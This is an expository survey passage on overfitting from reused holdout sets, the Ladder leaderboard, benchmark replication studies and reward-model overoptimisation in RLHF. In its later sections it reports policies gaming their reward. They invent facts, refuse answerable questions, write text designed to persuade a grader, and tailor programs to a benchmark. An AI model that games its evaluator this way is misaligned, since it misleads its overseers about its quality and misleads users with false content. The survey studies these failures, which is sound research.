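With a holdout set of n examples, the noise-adding algorithms can answer roughly n² adaptive queries at a fixed accuracy, so doubling the set quadruples the number of queries. Hardt and Ullman showed in 2014 that no efficient algorithm could answer about n³. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) lowered this limit to about n², which essentially matches the known algorithms. Better constants can't remove this limit on how the number of queries grows with n.

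The proof constructs an analyst who works out from the answers which examples are in the sample, then asks a query on which that sample is unrepresentative. The technique comes from the watermarking of films and software, which publishers use to trace pirated copies to the customers who leaked them. Encryption hides how each query treats examples outside the sample, so the algorithm answering the queries can't compute the right answer directly. The result therefore assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also requires data with enough attributes that the number of possible examples grows faster than any power of n. If the number of attributes is of order n², the limit holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing time.

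This analyst knows the population and is trying to make the algorithm fail. The n² limit means that no efficient method can guarantee accurate answers to more queries than that against every possible analyst. It doesn't predict what will happen to developers who are trying to find a better model rather than break the algorithm.

### Answering less

The limit applies to algorithms that must estimate every query accurately. A leaderboard only has to track the best score so far, and Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to do that. If a submission beats the current best score by more than a margin η, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the participant doesn't learn how close the attempt came.

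Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there are at most about 1/η improvements. The whole exchange can be reconstructed from when they happened and what the new scores were. With k submissions there are therefore at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) possible exchanges, and a participant's next submission depends only on which one has occurred. Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error for every submission that could arise in any of them. With the best choice of η, the error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). As with fixed queries, the number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, but the error shrinks more slowly with n.

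In Blum and Hardt's simulation on 4,000 labels, a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically resisted an adapted random-guess attack. But Zheng found another attack on that version, which starts from a submission that is half ones and half zeros and swaps one of each at a time. Zheng's error bound for a simplified Ladder also grows with the number of accounts, M, and is of order (M log k / n)^(1/3). A participant who opens a new account for every submission gets a score each time, as on an ordinary leaderboard.

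Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, restrict the answers further. The analyst proposes a hypothesis and learns only whether it passed on the holdout set, with no score or p-value. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the analyst could have listed the same hypotheses in advance by assuming each one would fail. The bound for fixed queries therefore applies, even though the analyst waited for each answer. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate uses the same principle with failure as the rare result, allowing many checks as long as only a few detect overfitting.

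The table gives the number of examples each bound requires to answer 1,000 queries with an error of at most 0.05 at 95% confidence. Sets of these sizes are provably large enough, but smaller ones may work in practice.

| What the analyst learns | Condition | Examples required |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages | All queries fixed in advance | 2,120 |
| Pass or fail | Stop at the first pass | 2,120 |
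| Whether a query overfits | At most 10 that do | 16,000 |
| Best score so far, to the nearest 0.05 | One account | 190,000 |
| Averages with normal noise | None | 1.1 million |
| Exact averages, each from a fresh part | None | 2.1 million |
| Thresholdout's answers, by Rogers and colleagues' bound | At most 10 from the holdout set | 2.3 million or more |
| Thresholdout's answers, by Theorem 25 | Fewer than 10 overfitted queries | 69 million |

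### Bias and information

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the bias of whatever analysis someone actually carried out, without prescribing a way of answering. Suppose an analyst considers several sample averages and uses the data to choose which one to report. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the values of the averages. It measures how much the choice depends on accidents of the sample. Then

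|average error of the reported value| ≤ w · √(2I/n)

where w describes the spread of the values on single examples and is at most ½ if they lie between 0 and 1. A choice made before seeing the data has I = 0 and therefore no bias. A choice among m averages has at most log m nats, which gives the √(2 log m) bound familiar from best-of-n.

Suppose a team compares 16 checkpoints by their win rates on the same 400 prompts and reports the highest. The bias is at most ½ · √(2 ln 16 / 400), or 5.9 percentage points. If the checkpoints are equally good, with true win rates of 50% and independent errors, the bias is about 4.4 points. If one checkpoint is so much better that it would win on almost any sample, the mutual information I and the bias are both close to zero. The bound can be smaller in such cases because it depends on the data as well as the procedure, while differential privacy's guarantee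 covers the worst-case data.

### Preference labels as a reused sample

A small holdout set of human judgements, used to compare checkpoints, meets most of the theory's assumptions. Each example is a prompt paired with a rater, and each query takes values between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning that the rater prefers the checkpoint's response to a fixed baseline's. If the team draws the prompts at random from the intended use and hires the intended raters, the average is unbiased for any checkpoint chosen in advance. The team also makes dozens of queries rather than thousands. Raters have to judge new responses for every checkpoint, so the team reuses only the prompts and perhaps the raters, and some of the noise is new each time.

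The remaining assumption is that developers learn about the holdout set only through the reported answers. That fails if a team reads the individual losses and adds training data to fix them. If the team tests all the checkpoints in one batch, the queries are fixed in advance and the error bound grows only logarithmically with their number. If each result influences the next training run, the queries are adaptive. The team can then report only whether a checkpoint beat the current best by a set margin, as the Ladder does, though this doesn't settle how many labels each comparison needs.

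By contrast, developers give the training process full access to its reward model, which is a function of the sample of preference labels. The reward model returns exact scores, with no added noise and no limit on queries. A run of 1,000 steps with 512 responses per step makes 512,000 queries, and most of them depend on earlier answers, because those answers changed the policy. The updates also resemble the random-guess attack. They make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, so they add up many small advantages, whether these come from real quality or from errors in the reward model.

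The number of queries matters less than this comparison suggests. Half a million queries to the reward model reveal no more about the labels than handing over the model itself, because further processing can't add information about them. If the reward model's training were differentially private with respect to the labels, the policy would have the same guarantee however long the optimisation lasted.

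Ordinary reward-model training offers no such protection, and counting the information in the labels doesn't provide it either. Given the prompts and responses, N binary labels contain at most N ln 2 nats of information. With that value, Russo and Zou's formula allows a bias of up to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, for any N. A useful bound would need evidence that the trained reward model retains much less than N ln 2 nats about its particular labels.

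Even a private reward model would violate two other assumptions of the theory. The theory assumes that the answer to a query fixed in advance is unbiased, as a sample average is. A reward model's score is a prediction, which can be wrong about a given response no matter how many labels the model was trained on. The theory also assumes a single population, but the labels describe responses from earlier policies, and the score is needed for responses from the optimised one. In Bastani and colleagues' treatment example, the data were unlimited and noise-free, so there was nothing to overfit, but the fitted line was still wrong at the treatment strength that optimisation chose.

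## Why have public test sets survived reuse, and does that carry over to reward models?

Machine learning researchers have reused a few public test sets for years, with exact scores and none of the safeguards that the theory recommends. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 small test images in ten classes. Most ImageNet papers report accuracy on the same 50,000 images, which cover 1,000 classes. Studies of these and other test sets have found much less overfitting than the worst case allows. Whether a reward model's scores would hold up as well depends on why the test sets did.

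### New images for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original collection procedures. For CIFAR-10, they selected 2,000 unused images from the same source, with two of the researchers standing in for the original labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 images from Flickr and paid crowd workers to check the labels. Published models were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet one.

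They split the drop into three parts:

drop in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which reuse has inflated the old score. The distribution gap comes from differences between the old and new image populations. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one point either way, so it can't explain the drop.

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test images, later models would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The order of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, though its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model dropped to third. In an earlier round of the CIFAR-10 work, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers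 Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), retuning the models' settings recovered only about 0.6 points.

The distribution gap, however, can be large. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled images. The sets differed only in how readily crowd workers had accepted the labels, yet average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one than on the original test set, and 2.1 points higher on another.

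Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to a selection effect like the optimizer's curse. The replication matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who accepted the label, using about ten workers per image. The new candidates were less clear on average, so workers had more often overrated the high-scoring ones by chance. With 40 new workers per image, the acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for their supposed matches. Correcting for this left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The remainder could come from a further difference between the images or from a roughly equal amount of overfitting in every model, which the replication can't rule out.

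### Public and private scores

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison because it usually splits a competition's test set at random, which leaves no distribution gap between the two parts. Participants see their scores on the public part, and scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

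In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and these averages centred on zero. Five competitions had larger differences, but each had a non-random split or very little independent test data. In a speech recognition competition, teams made 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public examples, yet even among the top tenth of submissions, public scores did not overstate private ones.

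There were some signs of overfitting. In an insurance competition, the top submissions scored about one point higher on the public part than on the private part. Across the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined most closely, gaps between public and private scores were often larger than random splitting would produce, especially among the best submissions. Individual teams can also overfit more than the average suggests. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a particle physics competition that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score and finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one.

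Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, but some current benchmarks have far fewer. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If 10,000 equally good systems each had an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the luckiest would score about 69%.

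### Tuning on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of deliberately tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with eight architectures per benchmark. For each architecture, they drew 30 random splits of the data and trained 30 models on each split with randomly chosen hyperparameters. From each group of 30, they picked the model with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy, then compared the two on the test set. If the two are equally good on fresh data, the average difference is how much tuning on the test set inflates the score.

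The main analysis covers three benchmarks: MNIST-1D (small artificial signals), CIFAR-10 and MRPC (recognising paraphrases). The ranges below are across architectures, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Average gap from test tuning | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
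| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

The gap was statistically significant for every architecture, but in 20 of the 24 pairs of architecture and benchmark it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Where there was no gap, both rules had nearly always chosen the same model. Tuning on the test set left the ranking of architectures unchanged on MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10 and swapped two adjacent architectures on MRPC.

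Comparing the bias with run-to-run noise makes it look more harmless than it is, because averaging over runs reduces noise but not bias. For one CIFAR-10 network, the gap was 0.11 points and the standard deviation was 0.22. The average of 30 runs has a standard error of 0.04, and the gap is nearly three times that. The search was also weak because it tried 30 settings at random, whereas a research community builds on earlier results for years.

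As a check, Fregonara and colleagues also trained models directly on the test data. The largest MNIST-1D network scored 64.6% when tuned on validation data, 65.6% when tuned on the test set, and 100% when trained on the test set. Reward optimisation falls between tuning on a test set and training on it. The policy doesn't train on the preference labels themselves, but it trains on scores from a model that was trained on them, and it receives a separate score for every response.

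### Similar models

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, argue that test sets have survived reuse partly because the competing models are so similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. Pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, while models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%.

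Only the images on which two models disagree affect the difference between their scores. An unusually easy sample of images therefore raises both scores but usually doesn't change their order. For two equally accurate models, an increase in agreement from 62% to 85% reduces the standard error of the difference by more than a third. Similar models also overfit less than the same number of unrelated ones. By the usual calculation, 50,000 images can test about 257,000 models chosen in advance, with every score within one point of its true value at 95% confidence. Mania and colleagues' bound, which accounts for similarity, allows about four times as many.

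Policies from one training run are also similar at first, because they share a starting model. That similarity protects against luck in the sample of test examples, but not against a reward model that consistently overrates long answers, since similar policies can all benefit from the same mistake.

The models on a leaderboard are similar partly because the test set has little influence on them. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers train models on a fixed training set and use the test set only to choose among them, which limits the models they can reach. In RLHF, the reward model influences every update, so training can reach policies that developers would never have found by adjusting settings.

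### Many classes

A random guess is right half the time with two classes but only 0.1% of the time with 1,000, so the accuracy of a set of guesses reveals much less about the correct labels when there are many classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels, the number of queries needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

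Real attackers have prior knowledge about which labels are likely. The most effective attack on ImageNet that Feldman and colleagues tried used an existing model to narrow each image down to its two most likely classes, which made the problem almost binary. Even then, 5,000 queries raised the score by only about three points. Preference labels are already binary, so they lack the extra protection that comes from having many classes.

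### Few bits per query

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, estimate how much a model could have absorbed from a test set. They imagine an expert who knows everything published up to the day the test set was created and nothing since. They then estimate the length, in bits, of the shortest instructions that would let this expert reproduce the model. Those instructions must include any information from the test set that shaped the model. There are at most 2^k sets of instructions of k bits, so the bound for queries fixed in advance covers all of them and limits the error in the test score to about √(k/N) on N test examples.

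For ResNet-152, an influential ImageNet model, the estimates run from 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how Arora and Zhang encode English text and whether they assume the expert knows the methods of an earlier model. ResNet-152's top five guesses missed the correct class on 4.49% of test images. With 95% confidence, Arora and Zhang's upper bounds on the true error rate run from 7.4% to 9.5%, which leaves room for considerable overfitting but rules out a collapse in accuracy.

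In RLHF, the corresponding expert knows nothing published after the preference labels were collected. An instruction to train against "this reward model" is short, but the expert doesn't have the reward model, because it was trained on those labels. The instructions must therefore include its weights or the labels, which makes them too long to give a useful bound, and Russo and Zou's formula doesn't give one either. The method works much better for a separate holdout set of human labels that developers use only to choose among checkpoints, since specifying one of 16 checkpoints takes only four bits.

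Reinforcement learning can extract enough information to overfit a reward model, even though it gets little from each response. As *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains, the usual methods get one number, often just success or failure, for a response that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. At one bit each, a run with 512,000 responses could still receive 512,000 bits, about 500 times the largest estimate for ResNet-152. Much of that would be redundant, but a policy doesn't need many bits to exploit a simple error, such as a general preference for longer answers, which takes only a few bits to describe.

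Restricting feedback to overall scores doesn't prevent overfitting either if there are many queries and few examples. In a simulation in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), an attacker saw only the overall score on 200 test items. After 8,000 queries, it had overfitted the test set in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or reporting them through the Ladder prevented this, and the attack also failed with 3,200 items or more.

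This kind of overfitting can happen without a hostile developer. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes search loops in which a language model writes programs that are selected for their scores on a fixed benchmark. The models produced programs tailored to the benchmark's configurations, though nobody had told them to cheat.

### Inputs that the policy generates

A reward model scores a prompt together with a response that the policy generates, whereas an image classifier has no influence over its test images. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) accept that overfitting was not the main problem for classic benchmarks, but argue that generative models break those benchmarks' assumptions because the possible outputs are nearly unlimited, there is often no single correct answer, and earlier outputs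 affect later ones.

The benchmark studies are therefore more reassuring about reuse than about reward models. They found that small changes in the population of images can change accuracy by more than ten points, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such shifts may be a more pressing problem than reuse. When Recht and colleagues changed the images, every model was tested on the same new set, which helped preserve the ranking, whereas in RLHF each policy supplies its own responses. Fresh prompts don't remove a reward model's errors, so the equivalent of Kaggle's private score would be new human judgements of those responses.

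### Rankings and levels

An inflated score can still be useful for choosing between policies. For two policies,

difference in own-model score = difference in true value + difference in optimism

If two policies' scores are inflated by the same amount, the difference between the scores equals the difference in true value. The ranking is correct unless the worse policy's score is inflated more than the better one's by at least the difference in true value.

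This is most likely when both policies were optimised against the same proxy and have moved about equally far from the same starting policy. In the earlier Gaussian example, the proxy's score rises exactly twice as fast as the true reward, so the proxy doubles the policies' gains but ranks them correctly at every strength of optimisation. Once the true reward starts to fall, as it does in experiments with a simulated true reward, a more heavily optimised policy can have a higher score but a lower true reward. Comparing policies at similar KL divergence from the starting policy reduces this risk.

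KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. In the earlier example, a half-point bonus for long responses turned a policy's true gain of 0.30 into a measured gain of 0.45. Another policy might have a true gain of 0.35 and produce no more long responses than before, so its measured gain would also be 0.35. The reward model scores the worse policy higher, and the two policies could have the same KL divergence.

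Own-model scores are least suitable for comparing policies trained against different proxies, because a noisier proxy can produce a higher score. Suppose the true reward has variance 1, and two reward models have independent normal errors with variances 1 and 3. Best-of-16 with the more accurate model gives an average own-model score of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. With the noisier model, the average score rises to 3.53 but the average true reward falls to 0.88.

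Extra reward without extra ability has been observed on programming tasks. In a preregistered experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on the same tasks with two sets of automatic tests, one of which let more wrong programs pass. The weaker tests added 8.37 points of reward after 400 training steps, with no measured change in ability on held-out tasks. Training for twice as long did not increase the effect. The weaker tests did no visible harm to the policy, but comparing policies by the reward each was trained on would have favoured the one trained with those tests.

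### When selection is light

Best-of-4 is much closer to the benchmark case than a long reinforcement learning run is. The policy draws all four responses before the reward model scores any of them, so the queries don't depend on earlier scores. No response can become more than four times as likely as it was under the starting policy, and the KL divergence from that policy is at most 0.64 nats. Any error that is common among the selected responses must therefore occur fairly often in ordinary samples, where human raters can find it.

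Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses contain a flaw that makes the reward model rank them above all others. Best-of-4 selects a flawed response on 3.9% of prompts and best-of-64 on 47%. If only one response in 10,000 has the flaw, best-of-4 selects one on 0.04% of prompts. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because repeated updates can make a rare response common if its score is high enough.

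Even so, best-of-4 uses noisier scores than benchmark tuning does. A benchmark score averages over thousands of examples, so most random errors cancel. Best-of-4 picks each response by its own score, and in the Gaussian example half the gain (0.73 of 1.46) is error.

Choosing among whole models by average score is closer to the benchmark case, provided none of them was trained against the reward model. InstructGPT's developers chose among supervised models this way. If the reward model's errors average zero for each model and the spread of scores is the same, picking the best of four equally good models on 1,000 prompts inflates the winner's score by only about 0.05.

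Light selection also adds up if a team repeats it. If the team trains the policy to reproduce its best-of-4 responses and then applies best-of-4 again with the same reward model, the result is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original policy, and a third round makes it equivalent to best-of-64.

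## What do experiments with a simulated true reward show?

To find out when optimisation stops helping, researchers have to measure the true reward many times during a run and repeat this for different reward models, which costs too much with human ratings. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model's responses with a baseline's on 805 instructions, and the win rates had standard errors of about 1.8 percentage points. At that price, measuring ten runs twenty times each would cost about $48,000, and a drop of two percentage points between measurements could still be due to chance.

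### A model in place of the raters

The usual solution is a gold model, a large reward model that plays the part of the people. An experiment then has five steps:

1. The starting policy writes two responses to each of many prompts.
2. The gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a synthetic comparison.
3. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these comparisons.
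4. They optimise a policy against the proxy alone.
5. Both models score the policy's responses at each stage of optimisation.

The gold score takes the place of the true reward, so the proxy's optimism is its score minus the gold score. Scoring another thousand responses takes very little compute.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* established the design for language models. Its gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and its proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. All were built on GPT-3 networks. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers set aside a tenth of them to test the proxies. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy using best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and separately using reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

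To put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale, the researchers shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They also rescaled each proxy's scores so that the differences between them predicted the gold model's preference probabilities as well as possible.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts vary erratically, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

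### Two formulas for the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gain in gold score fitted one formula for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α controls the early gains, and β controls how soon they turn into losses. Both are positive and depend on the method and the proxy.

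For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. (The paper labels its plot of predicted maximum scores with α/2β, which is the position of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is β times that distance.

If α were 0.6 and β were 0.12 for best-of-n (invented values), the gain would peak at 0.75 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats or an n of about 1,400. The curve is flat near the top, so best-of-16 would gain 0.59 and best-of-60,000 would gain 0.70. The gain would return to zero at d = 5, but this would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, so best-of-n is unlikely to undo all its gains in practice. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy.

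The proxy's own score kept rising, and at high KL divergence it grew roughly in proportion to d. If we treat it as a straight line with slope a, the optimism under best-of-n is

(a − α)d + βd²

The paper attributes the first term to selecting noise, as in the Gaussian formula, and the second mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. The second term is proportional to the KL divergence itself, so it eventually dominates.

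The proxy's score is misleading even at the best possible stopping point, where the true reward peaks. If a is at least α, the score there is at least α²/2β, which is twice the true gain. In the example, the proxy's score would show a gain of at least 1.50 when the true gain is 0.75.

The factor of two is approximate because the proxy's scores did not follow an exact straight line. The researchers could not find a formula that predicted those scores well, so the experiments give a law for the gold score but no equally reliable law for optimism.

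The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. But they chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the data from all their experiments on proxy size and data size. This second formula gives the curve an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must fail for very small changes to the policy.

### What moves the peak

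Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, and only β fell as size increased. Because the KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a modest fall in β can increase it greatly. For example, raising α/β from 3 to 3.5 multiplies it by about 2.7.

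More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Extra passes over the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced validation loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

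The coefficients didn't follow a clean trend as the amount of data grew. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for a trend with more recent models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. Each proxy's highest gold gain fitted a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By this formula, increasing M from 600 to about 10,000 gives half of the improvement that increasing it from 600 to 300,000 would give.

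Aouad and colleagues derived the shape from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these 2pM, which exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Increasing the KL divergence much above log(pM) therefore brings no further benefit and can only make the policy follow the proxy's errors.

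The good fit doesn't confirm the explanation, because real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, which this model rules out. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M instead of the square root of log M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find each proxy's peak. Developers without a gold model would have to guess where to stop and would usually gain less.

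Policy size made little difference to how far the proxy score exceeded the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

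The KL penalty did not solve the problem either. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty used, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score, so the gap between the two scores was larger. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

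Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare policies from different methods. The earlier advice to compare policies at similar KL divergence applies only within one method. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

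### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts the benefit of retraining the reward model on new labels between rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same in every round, the final gold score is β · d · log k higher than after a single round of length d. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would increase the gold score by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4, times as much as one round.

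Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting value once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The formula doesn't level off in this way, which suggests that its coefficients change between rounds.

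The best version pooled the labels from all rounds, but its last proxy was trained on four times as much data as its first. A fairer test of retraining used only the newest labels, so every proxy learned from the same number. This version did somewhat worse than pooling but still prevented the collapse seen in the first round. Labels on the current policy's own responses therefore help even when the amount of data stays the same.

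The most reliable approach was to start each round from the original policy and optimise it against the newest proxy. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, a better reward model didn't undo the earlier overoptimisation, and the policy's average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that the two moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round. Average scores did not fully show this gap, even in later rounds.

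### When the gold score levels off

Overoptimisation can appear as a plateau in the gold score rather than a fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies with a KL penalty for 600 steps and scored them with the average of two gold models. The proxy's score rose throughout, while the gold score rose and then stayed flat. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in the gold score, depending on the combination of policy and proxy.

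This share also changed during training. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, because nearly all the later gain was error. No fixed discount could have corrected the proxy's score throughout that run. A developer who saw only that score would have thought the policy was still improving steadily long after it had stopped.

What the policies learned depended on the proxy. Neither proxy distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail. Policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. Those trained against the Llama proxy left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. The gold score was an average over general instructions, where such questions are rare, so a flat average did not rule out serious damage on particular kinds of prompt.

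### When the gold model is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold standard. This model graded responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its grades. Some of these judges returned a grade immediately, while others reasoned first, which they had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges.

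Most policies trained against judges that didn't reason eventually received the top grade from their own judge, while their gold scores peaked and then dropped severely. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the drop but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, nor did a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. When the researchers read the responses of a Llama policy with very high gold scores, they found that it was no longer doing what users asked. Instead, it consistently wrote text designed to convince a grader that the response deserved a high grade, across the 100 examples they checked. The two curves alone would have suggested that reasoning had solved the problem. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to guard against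 the trick didn't stop it from working.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline's. In creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of comparisons, which put it above Gemini 2.5. The benchmark used different prompts, a different judge and pairwise comparisons instead of grades. But both judges come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another developer's model would not have.

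Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have been essential. When reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's grades alone, without its reasoning, policies trained against them lost gold score, as did policies trained against judges that didn't reason. A likely explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also learns what earns high grades from it. It would then share more of its errors with the gold judge, and a policy that exploits those shared errors would raise both scores. The judge's size also mattered, since policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still eventually lost gold score.

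Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite ranking of judges. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit users' votes, that compared stories without reasoning. Judges that answered directly produced better policies than reasoning judges in seven of eight matched settings, although the reasoning judges had agreed with the gold model more often before optimisation. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the reasoning judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, computed from pairwise wins, and then fell to 501. The policy trained against the direct judge peaked at 961.

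Reasoning judges did better in the study whose gold model reasoned, and direct judges did better in the study whose gold model answered directly. This match between judge and gold model may be a coincidence, because the studies also differed in task and training method. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with a different evaluator, and the result was inconclusive. Still, the studies' conflicting results are a reason not to treat one gold model's ranking of judges as a ranking by quality.

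### Correct answers as the gold standard

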